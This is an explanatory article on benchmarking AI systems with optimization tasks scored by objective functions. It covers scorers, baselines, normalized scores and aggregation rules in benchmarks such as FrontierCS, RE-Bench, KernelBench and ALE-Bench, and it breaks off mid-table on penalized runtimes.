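# Optimization Tasks as Tests of AI: Scoring by Objective Functions Instead of Answer Keys

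## What are optimization tasks scored by an objective function?

An optimization task is a problem with many permissible solutions and a rule, called the objective function, that gives each solution a number. The solver tries to make that number as large or as small as possible. In planning a delivery round, for example, any route that reaches every customer is permissible, and a shorter one is better. Researchers now use such tasks to test AI systems, especially language models that write programs. The AI system submits a solution, such as a route, a timetable, a faster program or a geometric arrangement. Code then measures how good the solution is, because there is no answer key to compare it with as there would be for an ordinary test question.

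### A delivery round with four stops

A van must leave a depot, visit four customers and return. The streets form a grid, so the distance between two addresses is the number of blocks east or west plus the number north or south. Customer A lives 6 blocks east and 3 north of the depot; B, 1 west and 3 north; C, 2 east and 1 north; and D, 1 east and 6 north. These addresses make up one *instance*, or concrete input, of the task, and a different set of addresses would make up another. A *feasible solution* is one that obeys all the task's constraints, here any route that starts and ends at the depot and visits each customer exactly once. The *objective function* assigns each feasible solution a number, which in this task is the length of the route in blocks, and the goal is to minimize it.

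| Round | Legs, in blocks | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Depot–A–B–C–D–depot | 9 + 7 + 5 + 6 + 7 | 34 |
| Depot–C–B–D–A–depot | 3 + 5 + 5 + 8 + 9 | 30 |
| Depot–C–A–D–B–depot | 3 + 6 + 8 + 5 + 4 | 26 |

Suppose one contestant submits the 30-block round and another submits the 26-block round. The *scorer*, the code that checks feasibility and computes the objective, confirms that each round visits all four customers and adds up its five distances. Both rounds are feasible, so the shorter one wins. The scorer doesn't use the length of the shortest possible round. The feasibility check matters as much as the addition, because a round that leaves out customer A can be as short as 18 blocks but deserves no credit.

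Many tests also give the contestant a *starting solution*, which works but is weak. Here it could be the 34-block round, which follows the alphabet. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks, gives every model the same initial programs, written by the people who contributed the tasks. A *reference solution* is a strong solution, usually by an expert, that serves as a yardstick. If the expert had found the round depot–C–A–B–D–depot, at 28 blocks, the 26-block round would beat it, so a reference solution is not an answer key. The *best-known value* is the best that anyone has reported for the instance, so far 26. Four customers allow only twelve different rounds, counting a round and its reverse as one, and checking all twelve shows that 26 is also the optimum. Most instances that researchers care about have too many possible solutions to check them all.

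### Why the best solution can stay out of reach

For *n* customers there are *n*!/2 possible delivery rounds, which is more than a billion billion for twenty customers. Finding the shortest round is hard because no known method does it quickly on every instance, however large. The number of possibilities alone doesn't make the problem hard, since twenty names have even more possible orderings and a computer alphabetizes them instantly.

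Theorists call such problems *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" when given the right evidence. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. "Is there a round of at most 27 blocks?" is such a question, and the 26-block round is the evidence. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every question in NP. Most researchers expect that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved it. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, puts the open question intuitively as whether computers can efficiently compute everything that they can efficiently verify. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed it as unsolved on 28 November. Five days earlier,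 Anthropic and OpenAI had released proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

In the meantime, people use *heuristics*, methods that look for good solutions but don't guarantee the best one. One heuristic for the van is to always drive to the nearest customer not yet visited. It produces the 30-block round, which begins well but ends with legs of 8 and 9 blocks. Another heuristic takes an existing round and reverses a stretch of it. Reversing the last three stops of the 30-block round replaces legs of 5 and 9 blocks with legs of 6 and 4, which gives the 26-block round. A contest program may try a huge number of such changes within its time limit. In *simulated annealing*, a standard technique, the program also accepts some changes that make the round worse,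 especially early on, so that it doesn't get stuck with a round that no single change can improve.

NP-hardness describes a problem across all its instances, including the worst, and does not make any particular instance unsolvable. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* reports a round trip of 15,386,177 seconds, about 178 days, with a proof that no other order of the stops is faster. The number of possible tours is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes, but the Waterloo method avoids trying them one by one. Newspapers regularly print that a computer would need centuries for a couple of dozen cities, a figure that assumes it must try every tour.

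It is usually much harder to prove that a tour is the shortest than to measure it. The University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju* reports that a heuristic search had found Korean tours of length 15,386,177 in three independent runs by 14 December 2024, and that the proof took about two months more. In the meantime, the team strongly suspected that this best-known value was optimal, and anyone with the table of walking times could have confirmed the tour's length by addition. Optimization tests depend only on the measurement. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, use the term "generator-verifier gap" for the difference between the effort of producing a good candidate and the effort of checking one.

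### Four families of task

Heuristic programming contests are the closest match to the van example. The Japanese contest organizer AtCoder set up its heuristic series for problems whose optimum is difficult to find, so contestants compete to find better solutions. One four-hour contest, "Food Delivery", limited programs to two seconds and 1,024 mebibytes of memory (AtCoder, 2021). Each program had to choose a prescribed number of requests from a large collection of pickup and drop-off pairs, then print a tour that reached each pickup before its drop-off. Contestants submitted a program that had to produce good tours for inputs they had not seen. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 AtCoder heuristic contests into a benchmark for AI systems. It contrasts them with exact-solution contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, where problems have an intended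 solution and graders mark submissions as correct or incorrect.

In code-speed tasks, the objective is running time. The contestant receives a slow program, and any rewrite is feasible if its outputs still agree with the original's, often within a small numerical tolerance. Many of these tasks concern *GPU kernels*, small programs that carry out one numerical operation on a graphics processor. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes KernelBench, a benchmark that scores language models on the correctness and runtime of the kernels they write. Other tasks use ordinary processors. In one two-hour task in *AutoLab* (2026), every model starts from the same C program, which takes about 750 milliseconds to compute attention, a core operation of language models.

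Machine-learning competitions ask for a trained model. On Kaggle, the best-known platform, the organizers publish one part of a dataset, withhold another, and score each entry by how well it predicts the hidden part. The correct labels for the hidden rows are a kind of answer key, but nobody knows how accurate the best possible model would be. MLE-bench tests AI agents on a collection of Kaggle competitions. Imajuku and colleagues point out that it needs graphics processors and is expensive to run, whereas their own contest tasks need only ordinary processors. Scoring a solution, the easier half of the generator-verifier gap, is therefore harder for some tasks than for others.

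When the task is to construct a mathematical object, the result is usually compared with the best-known value in the literature. One of the earliest such results from a language model came from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolved programs to build large cap sets (sets of points with no three in a line). Its successor, AlphaEvolve, improved algorithms for multiplying matrices. HorizonMath, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has 113 mostly unsolved problems, only some of which are optimization tasks. In one of these, the task is to find seven rows of six whole numbers, each row rising from 0, such that all the differences between numbers in the same row are distinct across the whole table. The largest number should be as small as possible. The published record is 112, so a table passes if its largest number is 111 or less. Checking a table is easier than finding one, because the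 scorer only needs to compare 105 differences.

### The design of FrontierCS

FrontierCS, which Mang and colleagues released in December 2025, spans these families and states conditions that most such tests follow at least loosely. Its first version has 156 problems. The 107 algorithmic problems come mainly from programming contests, with the rules changed so that solutions earn partial scores. Doctoral students contributed the other 49 from unsolved questions in their own research on topics such as databases, operating systems and security.

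The first condition is that the optimum is unknown or practically unattainable. Whether a task meets this condition often depends on the limits imposed as much as on the problem. In one FrontierCS task, a program fills a bag with treasure from twelve categories without exceeding a set total mass or volume. Mang and colleagues describe exact solutions as generally infeasible on the large cases within the one-second time limit.

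Second, scoring must be deterministic. Code checks whether a solution is valid and gives it a number, and the same solution always gets the same number. The rules for the research problems expressly exclude a language model as judge. The kernel tasks don't quite meet this condition, because their score is the fraction of running time saved against a baseline program, and measured times vary slightly between runs even on the same machine.

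The third condition is a generator, a program that produces fresh instances of adjustable difficulty. It guards against test data that has leaked into a model's training and against solutions tuned to a few known inputs. Mathematical constructions usually don't meet this condition. The table of seven rows, for example, is a single fixed instance. Wang and colleagues rely instead on the fact that training text can't contain a solution nobody has found.

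A featured example in FrontierCS is polyomino packing. A polyomino is a shape made of unit squares joined edge to edge, like the pieces in *Tetris*. Each instance contains every distinct polyomino up to some size, and the submitted program may shift, rotate and flip them to fit them without overlap into as small a rectangle as it can. The measure is density, the share of the rectangle that the pieces cover. On the instance that Mang and colleagues illustrate, a human expert's program reached 87% and GPT-5's reached 47%. Both packings were valid, so a test that checked only validity would have given them the same score.

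That gap dates from December 2025, when GPT-5 had to write its program in one go, without running it or seeing a score. It also tended to store the packing as a list of moves, which makes overlaps hard to detect, and about 30% of its attempts were invalid. When the researchers added an instruction to store the rectangle as a two-dimensional array, the share of attempts scoring zero fell to about 10%, and nearly 80% of attempts scored between 80 and 85 out of 100. Repeated search also helps. On a later set of 172 problems, *AdaEvolve* (2026) raised GPT-5's mean score from 20.64 with a single call to 61.33 with fifty.

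Problem selection is another reason to be careful with the human lead. Reviewers admitted an algorithmic problem to FrontierCS only if the human reference solution was significantly stronger than the best model's. This excluded problems on which models already did well, which accounts for some of the gap between people and models at release. The gap may still be real, but its size reflects the problems that passed this filter more than computer science in general. The collection has since grown to 240 problems in the 2026 conference version of *FrontierCS*.

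### What the test maker still has to supply

Optimization tasks appeal to test makers because they can write one without knowing the best solution. They normally have to know the answer to an exam question, so an exam can be no harder than what they, or someone they can consult, are able to solve. For an optimization task, they only need to recognize a better solution. Imajuku and colleagues add that scores can keep rising after AI systems have overtaken the best human experts, because the true optimum is better still. Nobody has to read the submissions, and the score reflects partial progress. Test makers still have a good deal of work to do, most of it on the instances, scorer, limits and yardstick.

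Test designers have to choose instances whose sizes and layouts allow better methods to get visibly better results. Almost any sensible program would find the 26-block route on the four-stop round, so scores on it would not separate strong methods from weak ones. A generator with badly chosen settings can produce thousands of instances that are just as uninformative.

Each task has its own scoring program, which can contain mistakes. If the van's scorer didn't check for missing customers, the 18-block round would rank first, and contestants who noticed would stop visiting A. Each ALE-Bench task comes with a statement, a scorer, a tool that draws what a program did, and the original contest's leaderboard. Each research problem in FrontierCS also needs its own computing environment, with scripts that set it up and grade a submission on a fresh machine without human help.

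Time and memory limits determine what kind of skill a task rewards. For most algorithmic problems in FrontierCS, a program that exceeds either limit gets no credit, and finishing early earns no extra credit. Mang and colleagues chose this rule so that a higher score would reflect a better strategy rather than more computation. In a kernel task, however, the objective function measures only running time.

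An objective value needs a reference point because it is hard for an outsider to interpret alone. A result of twenty-six blocks could be excellent or routine. ALE-Bench can use the rankings of the people who entered the original contests, typically about a thousand per contest. FrontierCS uses reference solutions from experts, with a trivial baseline below them. In its algorithmic track, these experts are of the standard of finalists in the world collegiate programming championship. A reference can still rest on little evidence. One FrontierCS problem, adapted from the 2025 informatics olympiad, asks for the smallest possible square map in which exactly the prescribed pairs of countries touch. A map whose side is 1.5 times the number of countries earns the full score of 100. That ratio comes from a single contestant's submission, and it is unclear whether anyone can do better.

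## What should a score be measured against?

An objective value such as 26 blocks or 80 milliseconds means little alone, so test makers compare it with at least one baseline. The choice of baseline largely determines what the score means. Some tests use a trivial solution, which any sensible attempt should beat. Others use a software default, the result a programmer gets from a standard library without special effort. The baseline can also be a strong solution that an expert writes for the test, or code that researchers published with a paper. If people have already competed on a task, test makers can use their leaderboard, as with Kaggle's medal thresholds.

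### Placing a result between two fixed points

Many tests use two baselines at once. The starting solution gets 0, the reference solution gets 1, and every other result falls on the straight line through them:

normalized score = (score − start) / (reference − start)

Suppose a program takes 300 milliseconds at the start, an expert's version takes 100, and a contestant's takes 80. The contestant has saved 220 milliseconds and the expert 200, so the contestant's score is 220/200, or 1.10. A contestant who slows the program down to 400 milliseconds gets −0.5. The formula, (contestant − start) / (expert − start), works whether the goal is to maximize or minimize, because when the goal is to minimize, an improvement makes both differences negative and the signs cancel.

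A linear scale gives every saved millisecond equal credit, which is questionable for running times. In this example, cutting 300 milliseconds to 150 adds 0.75 to the score, while cutting 100 to 50 adds only 0.25, although both changes double the speed. The score also cannot exceed 1.5, because running time cannot fall below zero. A logarithmic scale gives equal credit for equal ratios. The score becomes log(start/achieved) divided by log(start/reference), and each doubling of speed adds about 0.63. The 80-millisecond program scores about 1.20 on this scale and 1.10 on the linear one. Both figures are correct, so a report of "1.2 times the expert" is hard to interpret unless it states the scale.

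The two fixed points matter even more than the scale, as a few invented cases show.

| Start (ms) | Reference (ms) | Achieved (ms) | Linear score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 80 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 300 | 200 | 80 | 2.20 | 3.26 |
| 300 | 280 | 260 | 2.00 | 2.07 |
| 300 | 100 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

With a weaker reference of 200 milliseconds, the same 80-millisecond program gets twice the linear score. If the expert saved only 20 milliseconds, a contestant who saves 40 scores 2.00 with a program that takes just 13% less time than the original. Such a small gap between start and reference also magnifies measurement error. A 5-millisecond timing error moves the score by 0.25, compared with 0.025 when start and reference are 200 milliseconds apart. A very slow starting program lifts mediocre results towards 1, because nearly all of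 the improvement needed to match the reference is easy to make.

The van's delivery round has the same problem. With the 34-block round as the start and the 28-block round as the reference, the optimal 26-block round gets 1.33, the highest possible score. If the test maker had used the 30-block round as the reference, the 28-block round would get 1.5 even though it isn't optimal.

### RE-Bench and the expert's solution

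METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, released RE-Bench in November 2024. Human experts and AI agents attempted its seven machine-learning research engineering tasks under the same time budgets. In "Optimize LLM Foundry", the contestant must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. "Scaling Law Experiment" concerns the formulas that predict how a model improves as it grows, and the contestant doesn't see a score while working. In "Finetune GPT-2 for QA", the contestant trains an older language model to answer questions. In "Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest", the contestant builds software around a model so that the model can solve programming-contest problems.

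Each task's scores are measured against a human-written reference solution, but they can also be compared with the results of people who attempted the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, needed to classify every attempt as a success or a failure. They rated each RE-Bench task as eight hours of human work and set its pass mark at the average score of the human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours. This average measures what a skilled person typically achieves in a working day, while the reference solution shows what an expert can achieve. The two levels may differ, so an AI agent could match the human average on a task and still score well below 1, the reference solution's score.

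Comparisons between scores should also account for how the time budget was used, because an agent can divide the same number of hours in different ways. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Framework Report* (2025) describes a total budget of 32 hours per task, split into 16 attempts of two hours each. The testers ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them, and took the best score in each sample. For Scaling Law Experiment, they averaged the scores instead, because an agent that can't see its scores has no way to pick its best attempt. They left out the question-answering and Rust tasks, which need internet access. The Google figures therefore cover five of the seven tasks and mostly describe the best of many short attempts, which is rather different from a person working for 32 hours without starting over.

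On these five tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, and about the same on the other three. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in "Deep Think" mode. Both averages are above the level of the human-written solutions, but Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold it uses to warn of models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

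Google DeepMind regards RE-Bench as covering a narrow subset of what AI researchers do. It treats a low score as evidence that a model is unlikely to speed up AI progress much, but that doesn't commit it to treating a high score as evidence that a model will. A score of 1 represents only the quality of one reference solution per task, and an average above 1 can come from large wins on a few tasks.

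Optimize LLM Foundry was one of those wins, and it shows how the scales differ. The script originally took 300 seconds, the human reference took 94, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got it down to 47. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human baseline score, which fits the 94-to-47 ratio of running times. The result would be 1.23 on the linear start-to-reference scale and 1.60 on the logarithmic scale.

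### Software defaults and KernelBench

Writing an expert solution for every task is slow, and RE-Bench has only seven tasks. Using a software default as the baseline takes the test maker almost no work, so a much larger collection is practical. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 workloads written in PyTorch, the standard library for machine learning, and uses PyTorch's own speed as the baseline. A hundred of the tasks are single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, another hundred are short sequences of operations, and the remaining fifty are complete neural-network architectures.

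For each task, the language model receives working PyTorch code and returns a replacement, usually with new GPU kernels. The scorer runs both programs on five sets of random inputs and checks that their outputs agree. In a trial with 100 generated kernels, five inputs produced the same results as a hundred, although later work found exploitable weaknesses. The scorer then runs each program three times to warm up the processor and averages the times of the next hundred runs. The speedup is the baseline's time divided by the new program's time, so a program that takes 1 millisecond where PyTorch takes 2 has a speedup of 2.

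Ouyang and colleagues combine correctness and speed in a measure that they call fast_p:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup greater than p) / (all tasks)

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks. Three of its kernels give wrong outputs, four are correct but slower than PyTorch, and three are correct with speedups of 1.1, 1.5 and 2.6. Its fast_0, the share of correct kernels, is 70%. Its fast_1 is 30% and its fast_2 is 10%. Because each kernel either clears the threshold p or doesn't, one very large speedup can't dominate the score, as it could in an average of speedups. But fast_1 also gives the same credit for a speedup of 1.01 as for one of 10. Test makers can raise p as models improve, or look at several values of p together.

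The first results were low. With a single attempt per task, DeepSeek-R1 had a fast_1 of 12% on single operations, 36% on sequences and 2% on full architectures. When Ouyang and colleagues let it revise its kernels over ten turns, with error messages and timing data after each, these figures rose to 43%, 72% and 18%. Both sets of results date from February 2025 and are now useful mainly as evidence about the baseline.

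PyTorch's default mode, Eager, runs each operation as the program reaches it. It is a strong baseline on many single operations because it calls kernels that specialists have tuned for years. It is weaker on sequences, because it typically moves intermediate results through the graphics processor's large, slow memory between operations. A programmer can avoid this by *fusing* several operations into one kernel, which keeps intermediate results in the processor's small, fast memory. PyTorch's automatic compiler, torch.compile, does much of this fusion itself. A model that beats Eager on a sequence may therefore have gained no more speed than a user could get by switching on the compiler.

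One of the largest speedups in the original tests has a similar explanation. The task was to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on the main diagonal. The PyTorch code performed the full multiplication, zeros included. A generated kernel just scaled each row and ran 13 times as fast. The speedup was real, but much of it came from how inefficient the original code was.

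The score also depends on which compiler setting serves as the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues compared the same single-attempt kernels with several. On sequences of operations, OpenAI's o1 had a fast_1 of 24% against Eager, 19% against the compiler's default setting, 8% against a more aggressive setting and 37% against another that uses a different technique. On single operations, switching from Eager to the default compiler even raised the scores, in DeepSeek-R1's case from 12% to 38%, because the compiler adds a small delay that makes up a large share of a short task's running time.

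The score also depends on the hardware. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% on sequences with one type of Nvidia processor, and the same kernels scored 47% on another. A future PyTorch release with faster kernels would lower the scores of old submissions. Two KernelBench results are therefore comparable only if they come from the same processor, PyTorch version and setting.

Later benchmarks have sought stricter baselines. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) treats the performance of automatically compiled code as the practical minimum. Its tests suggest that models rarely surpass this level when arithmetic is the bottleneck, but can beat Eager when data movement is the bottleneck and fusion helps. *FastKernels* (2026) uses the kernels in leading production software for running language models. It also notes that some of KernelBench's workloads come from an earlier generation of neural networks, such as AlexNet.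 SOL-ExecBench compares kernels with a "speed-of-light" bound for the hardware instead of with other software.

### Published research code as the bar

Published research is another source of expert solutions. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) builds a benchmark from programs that researchers released with their papers. It removes the part of each program that implements the paper's contribution and gives an AI agent the rest. The agent must fill the gap with something better than the original. The deleted code serves as the human reference. It already runs inside the surrounding program, and the researchers have already chosen workloads to test it on.

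The benchmark has 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, from databases and cryptography to robotics. Forty-seven come from published code, and one is an original code-breaking challenge. One task builds on SVG-EAR, a method for making AI video generation faster. Video models spend most of their time on attention, the operation that relates each part of the video to the others. SVG-EAR computes attention exactly for the blocks where estimates would be worst and estimates the other blocks from averages. Mang and colleagues deleted the component that decides which blocks to compute exactly, along with three of its routines. The program still calls the missing functions, so the agent has to write them.

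To pass, the agent's version must meet four conditions, all relative to the deleted code:

| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Running time | at most 0.96 times the reference's |
| PSNR (pixel-by-pixel accuracy) | within 0.25 decibels of the reference's |
| SSIM (similarity of image structure) | within 0.01 of the reference's |
| LPIPS (difference as a neural network perceives it) | within 0.005 of the reference's |

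The agent must therefore save at least 4% of the time while keeping the picture quality nearly unchanged.

An agent has five hours per task and may submit a patch, a set of changes to the permitted files, at any time. A separate judge program returns a score on a set of development workloads but doesn't reveal how the human reference scored. At the end, the agent names one patch as final. The judge tests it on workloads the agent has not seen, and the patch passes only if it beats the reference on every measure and every one of these workloads.

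The agent has no internet access, so it can't download the missing code. But it may have seen the code in training, since one task comes from a 2008 paper and another from a 2017 paper. On SVG-EAR, recalling the deleted code perfectly would not be enough, because an exact copy would take 1.00 times the reference's running time and the limit is 0.96.

Mang and colleagues tested 12 models, each with one *harness*, the software around a model that runs its tool calls and submits its patches. Every agent attempted every task once. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%), and each of the other agents passed fewer than half. Of the 32 tasks that at least one agent passed, Claude Opus 5.5 passed all but four. No agent passed any of the other 16 tasks. With one run per task, small differences between agents mean little, and the statistical intervals separate only agents whose pass rates are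 far apart.

Those intervals belong to a capability index, which places agents and tasks on one scale. In the underlying statistical model, each agent has a strength and each task a difficulty, and an agent whose strength equals a task's difficulty passes it half the time. The median task is about as difficult as the strongest agent can handle. The index also uses the margin between each final score and the reference's score on the same task, divided by the spread of scores on that task or by 5.78 points, whichever is larger. Without this minimum, a tiny lead could become a huge one on a task where all agents score nearly alike, much as a small distance between start and reference inflates scores.

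Which agent leads depends on how much each run may cost. Mang and colleagues recalculated the index under several spending limits, counting any run still going at the limit as having no submission. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads at the smallest budgets and Claude Opus 5.5 at the largest. DeepSeek's lead is uncertain because its cost figures are lower bounds and its position depends on the assumed token price. Two OpenAI models show a clearer trade-off. GPT-6.1 Sol passes less often than GPT-6 Astra, but its runs cost far less.

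### Why a higher score can still fail

Each FrontierCS 2 run gets a pass or fail and a final score from 0 to 100, which combines the run's results in a way that varies by task. Most runs with a higher final score than the human reference still fail. A large gain in one place can make up for a loss elsewhere when the final score is calculated, but not when deciding whether the run passes. Some runs also pass with a final score equal to or below the reference's.

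On SVG-EAR, GPT-6 Astra came closest to passing. It kept the researchers' design but added a check on the actual error. Every few steps of video generation, its program computes a small sample of the attention exactly, compares it with the estimates, and chooses the smallest amount of exact computation that keeps the error within a limit. Its version was faster than the deleted code on every test clip, and its videos were on average closer to what full attention would have produced, but it failed because two clips missed the image-quality limits. Most other agents also beat the reference's time on every clip and would have passed a test of speed alone, but none stayed within all the quality limits.

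The strict rule makes sense for someone who wants to replace the original code, since a user with one of those two clips would get a worse video. It is less suited to measuring how much an agent has contributed, because an agent that narrowly misses one limit fails just like one that submits nothing, and a pass doesn't show how large the improvement was. In a task on private database lookups, where the server must not learn which entry the client reads, most agents passed. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a long list of values in each reply with two checksums, a technique from disk storage, and shrank the messages far more than any other passing agent. GPT-6.1 Sol shrank them much less but got a slightly higher final score.

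Both the pass mark and the score can also leave out a drawback that isn't in the objective. In one task, models design a circuit that decides which data packet a network device sends next. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol passed. Claude Opus 5.5's circuit has the best final score because it is the fastest, but on the largest test it also uses the most hardware of the three. Gemini 4 Argon's circuit is faster than the reference and about the same size, so an engineer with limited space on the chip might well prefer it.

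## How are scores on different instances combined?

Most tests run each program on many instances, so the test maker needs a rule for combining the results into one ranking. Different rules can produce different winners from the same measurements.

Most rules belong to one of three families. Suppose the goal is to minimize a cost. Let *x* be an entrant's cost on an instance and *b* the lowest cost that any entrant reached on it. The entrant's total over all instances is then one of these:

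absolute total = sum of *x* (lower is better)

relative total = sum of *b*/*x* (higher is better)

rank-based total = sum of places, counting 1 for the best entrant on an instance, 2 for the next, and so on (lower is better)

When the goal is to maximize, the relative rule uses *x*/*b* instead, with *b* as the highest value. Either way, an entrant can earn at most 1 per instance.

### The same results with different winners

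Two programs, A and B, run on three instances:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost on instance 1 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Cost on instance 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Cost on instance 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Total cost | 1,024 | 1,120 |
| Sum of best/cost | 2.67 | 2.91 |
| Sum of places | 5 | 4 |

A wins on total cost because its cost is 100 lower than B's on instance 1 and only 2 higher on each of the others. B wins under the relative and rank-based rules. The relative rule gives every instance equal weight, whatever its size. B scores 1,000/1,100, or 0.91, on instance 1, while A scores 10/12, or 0.83, on each of the small ones.

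A company that has to pay all three bills should choose A, which costs 96 less. If the instances are samples of one kind of job whose size happens to vary, B is probably the better choice for the next job, though three instances are weak evidence.

Now a third program, C, enters with costs of 5,000, 1 and 1. The relative totals become 2.20 for C, 1.17 for A and 1.11 for B, so A has overtaken B although neither program has changed. C's much lower costs on the two small instances shrink B's lead over A from 0.17 to less than 0.02 on each. A's lead of 0.09 on instance 1 stays the same and is now larger than B's two leads combined.

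The total costs of A and B don't depend on C. The sums of places change, to 7 for A and 6 for B, but B stays ahead. Other newcomers could reverse that order too. Suppose that, instead of C, two programs enter, one with costs of 1,050, 20 and 20 and the other with costs of 1,060, 30 and 30. Both lose to A on every instance, but they push B from second place to fourth on instance 1, so A now beats B with a sum of 5 against 6. Adding up places is the same as an election method called the Borda count, so voting theorists know this problem well.

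Another weakness of ratios is that they require a meaningful zero. If the delivery van first had to drive 1,000 blocks from another city, the totals for the 26-block and 34-block rounds would differ by less than 1%, and a relative rule would give them nearly the same score.

### Which rule AtCoder uses

AtCoder's contests usually add up raw scores. In the *Introduction to Heuristics Contest*, for example, a submission's score is its total over 50 test cases. "Food Delivery" has 100 cases, and a route of length *T* earns 100,000,000/(1,000 + *T*) points, rounded to a whole number. This rule is absolute, since no other contestant's result enters the formula, but the same reduction in length earns more on a shorter route. Shortening a route from 5,000 to 4,000 adds 3,333 points, while shortening one from 9,000 to 8,000 adds 1,111.

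Converting lengths to points also makes zero the worst score instead of the best, so zero is a natural score for a failed case. AtCoder went further in "Food Delivery" and gave the whole submission zero if it failed any of the 100 cases.

Imajuku and colleagues list exceptions to the usual rule. The 16th AtCoder Heuristic Contest divided each contestant's score on a case by the highest score anyone got on it. The 17th, where lower was better, divided the lowest score by the contestant's own, and the 25th used the contestant's place on each case. These rules probably exist because some generators produce cases whose scores differ greatly in size, so a few cases would dominate a plain sum. "Food Delivery" hardly has this problem, because every case uses the same map and has 1,000 orders, of which the program must deliver 50.

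Problem setters can also score different kinds of instances separately. AtCoder's page for the team final of its first Masters Championship (2024) describes one problem split into several tasks that differ only in how the inputs are generated. A team's total is the sum of its best scores on the tasks, so it can submit a different program for each kind of input. Topcoder, another contest organizer, has no fixed formula either. Its *Rules & Regulations* allow the scoring criteria to change from round to round.

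When ALE-Bench adds an AI system to an old contest with relative scoring, it recomputes all the human contestants' scores too, so the AI system's results can change the order of two people who competed years earlier. With around a thousand contestants, the best human result on each case is probably hard to beat by a wide margin, so an upset as large as C's is unlikely.

Results from different contests can likewise be combined as an average or as a rating. AtCoder converts a contestant's place in each contest into a "performance", usually between 0 and 3,500, and derives an overall rating from these. The rating doesn't fall after a bad contest, which encourages people to keep entering and take risks. In the first ALE-Bench tests, in 2025, OpenAI's o3 had an average performance of 1,044, well below the human average of 1,260, yet its rating of 1,456 was above the human average of 1,414. GPT-4.1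 had a higher rating than GPT-4.1 mini but a lower average performance. Imajuku and colleagues recommend the average for AI systems, because one exceptional result can inflate a rating. The models had also attempted all 40 contests, whereas a person who has entered only a few may have a rating far below their real skill.

### Averaging speedups and running times

Suppose two programs take 10 seconds each, and an AI system makes one of them ten times as fast but can't improve the other. The arithmetic mean of the speedups, 10 and 1, is 5.5. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 3.16. The total time to run both programs falls from 20 seconds to 11, which is a speedup of 1.82.

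The arithmetic mean of *running times* is easy to interpret because multiplying it by the number of jobs gives the total wait. It suits a user whose future work resembles the test set, including its long jobs. The arithmetic mean of *speedups* is much harder to defend. Suppose a new compiler makes one program four times as fast and another four times as slow. Its speedups over the old compiler are 4 and 0.25, with a mean of 2.125. The old compiler's speedups over the new one are 0.25 and 4, which have the same mean, so each compiler appears more than twice as fast as the other. The geometric mean is 1 whichever compiler is the baseline.

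The geometric mean of *n* values, one per instance, is the *n*th root of their product. Its main advantage is that the baseline cancels out when comparing two systems. If the systems take *x* and *y* seconds and the baseline takes *t*, their speedups are *t*/*x* and *t*/*y*, and the ratio of the first to the second is *y*/*x*. This happens on every instance, so the choice of baseline can't change the order of the two systems.

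The best entrant's cost is also a kind of baseline. If the test maker had multiplied each entrant's relative scores instead of adding them, C could not have reversed the order of A and B. Their order would then depend only on the geometric means of their costs, which are 52.4 for A and 47.9 for B whoever else enters.

The drawback of this stability is that very short jobs count as much as very long ones. Suppose solver X takes 1 second on one instance and 1,000 on another, while solver Y takes 0.1 and 2,000. Y's geometric mean is 14.1 seconds and X's is 31.6, so Y appears more than twice as fast. But Y takes about twice as long in total, and few users would accept waiting another 1,000 seconds on one instance to save 0.9 seconds on the other.

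The *shifted geometric mean* is a compromise. It adds a constant *s* to every running time before taking the geometric mean and subtracts it again afterwards:

shifted geometric mean = ((*t*₁ + *s*) × (*t*₂ + *s*) × … × (*t*ₙ + *s*))^(1/*n*) − *s*

With a shift of 10 seconds, X leads with 95.4 to Y's 132.5. Differences well below 10 seconds barely affect the result, while for much longer times the ratio still matters most. A shift of zero gives the ordinary geometric mean, and as the shift grows, the result approaches the arithmetic mean. The test maker therefore has to choose the shift before seeing the results, because otherwise the shift could also be used to pick the winner.

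### Counting failures

A solver that runs out of time on an instance has no running time to average for it. Leaving out unsolved instances would reward the solver for giving up on hard ones. A common alternative is the *penalized average runtime*, or PAR. Under PAR-2, each unsolved instance counts as twice the time limit, and the score is the arithmetic mean over all instances.

Suppose two solvers each attempt ten instances, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per instance. Solver P solves eight in 100 seconds each and fails on two. Solver Q solves nine in 400 seconds each and fails on one.

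| Rule | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out failures | 100 | 400 |
| PAR-1 (failure counts as 1,000 seconds) | 280 | 460 |
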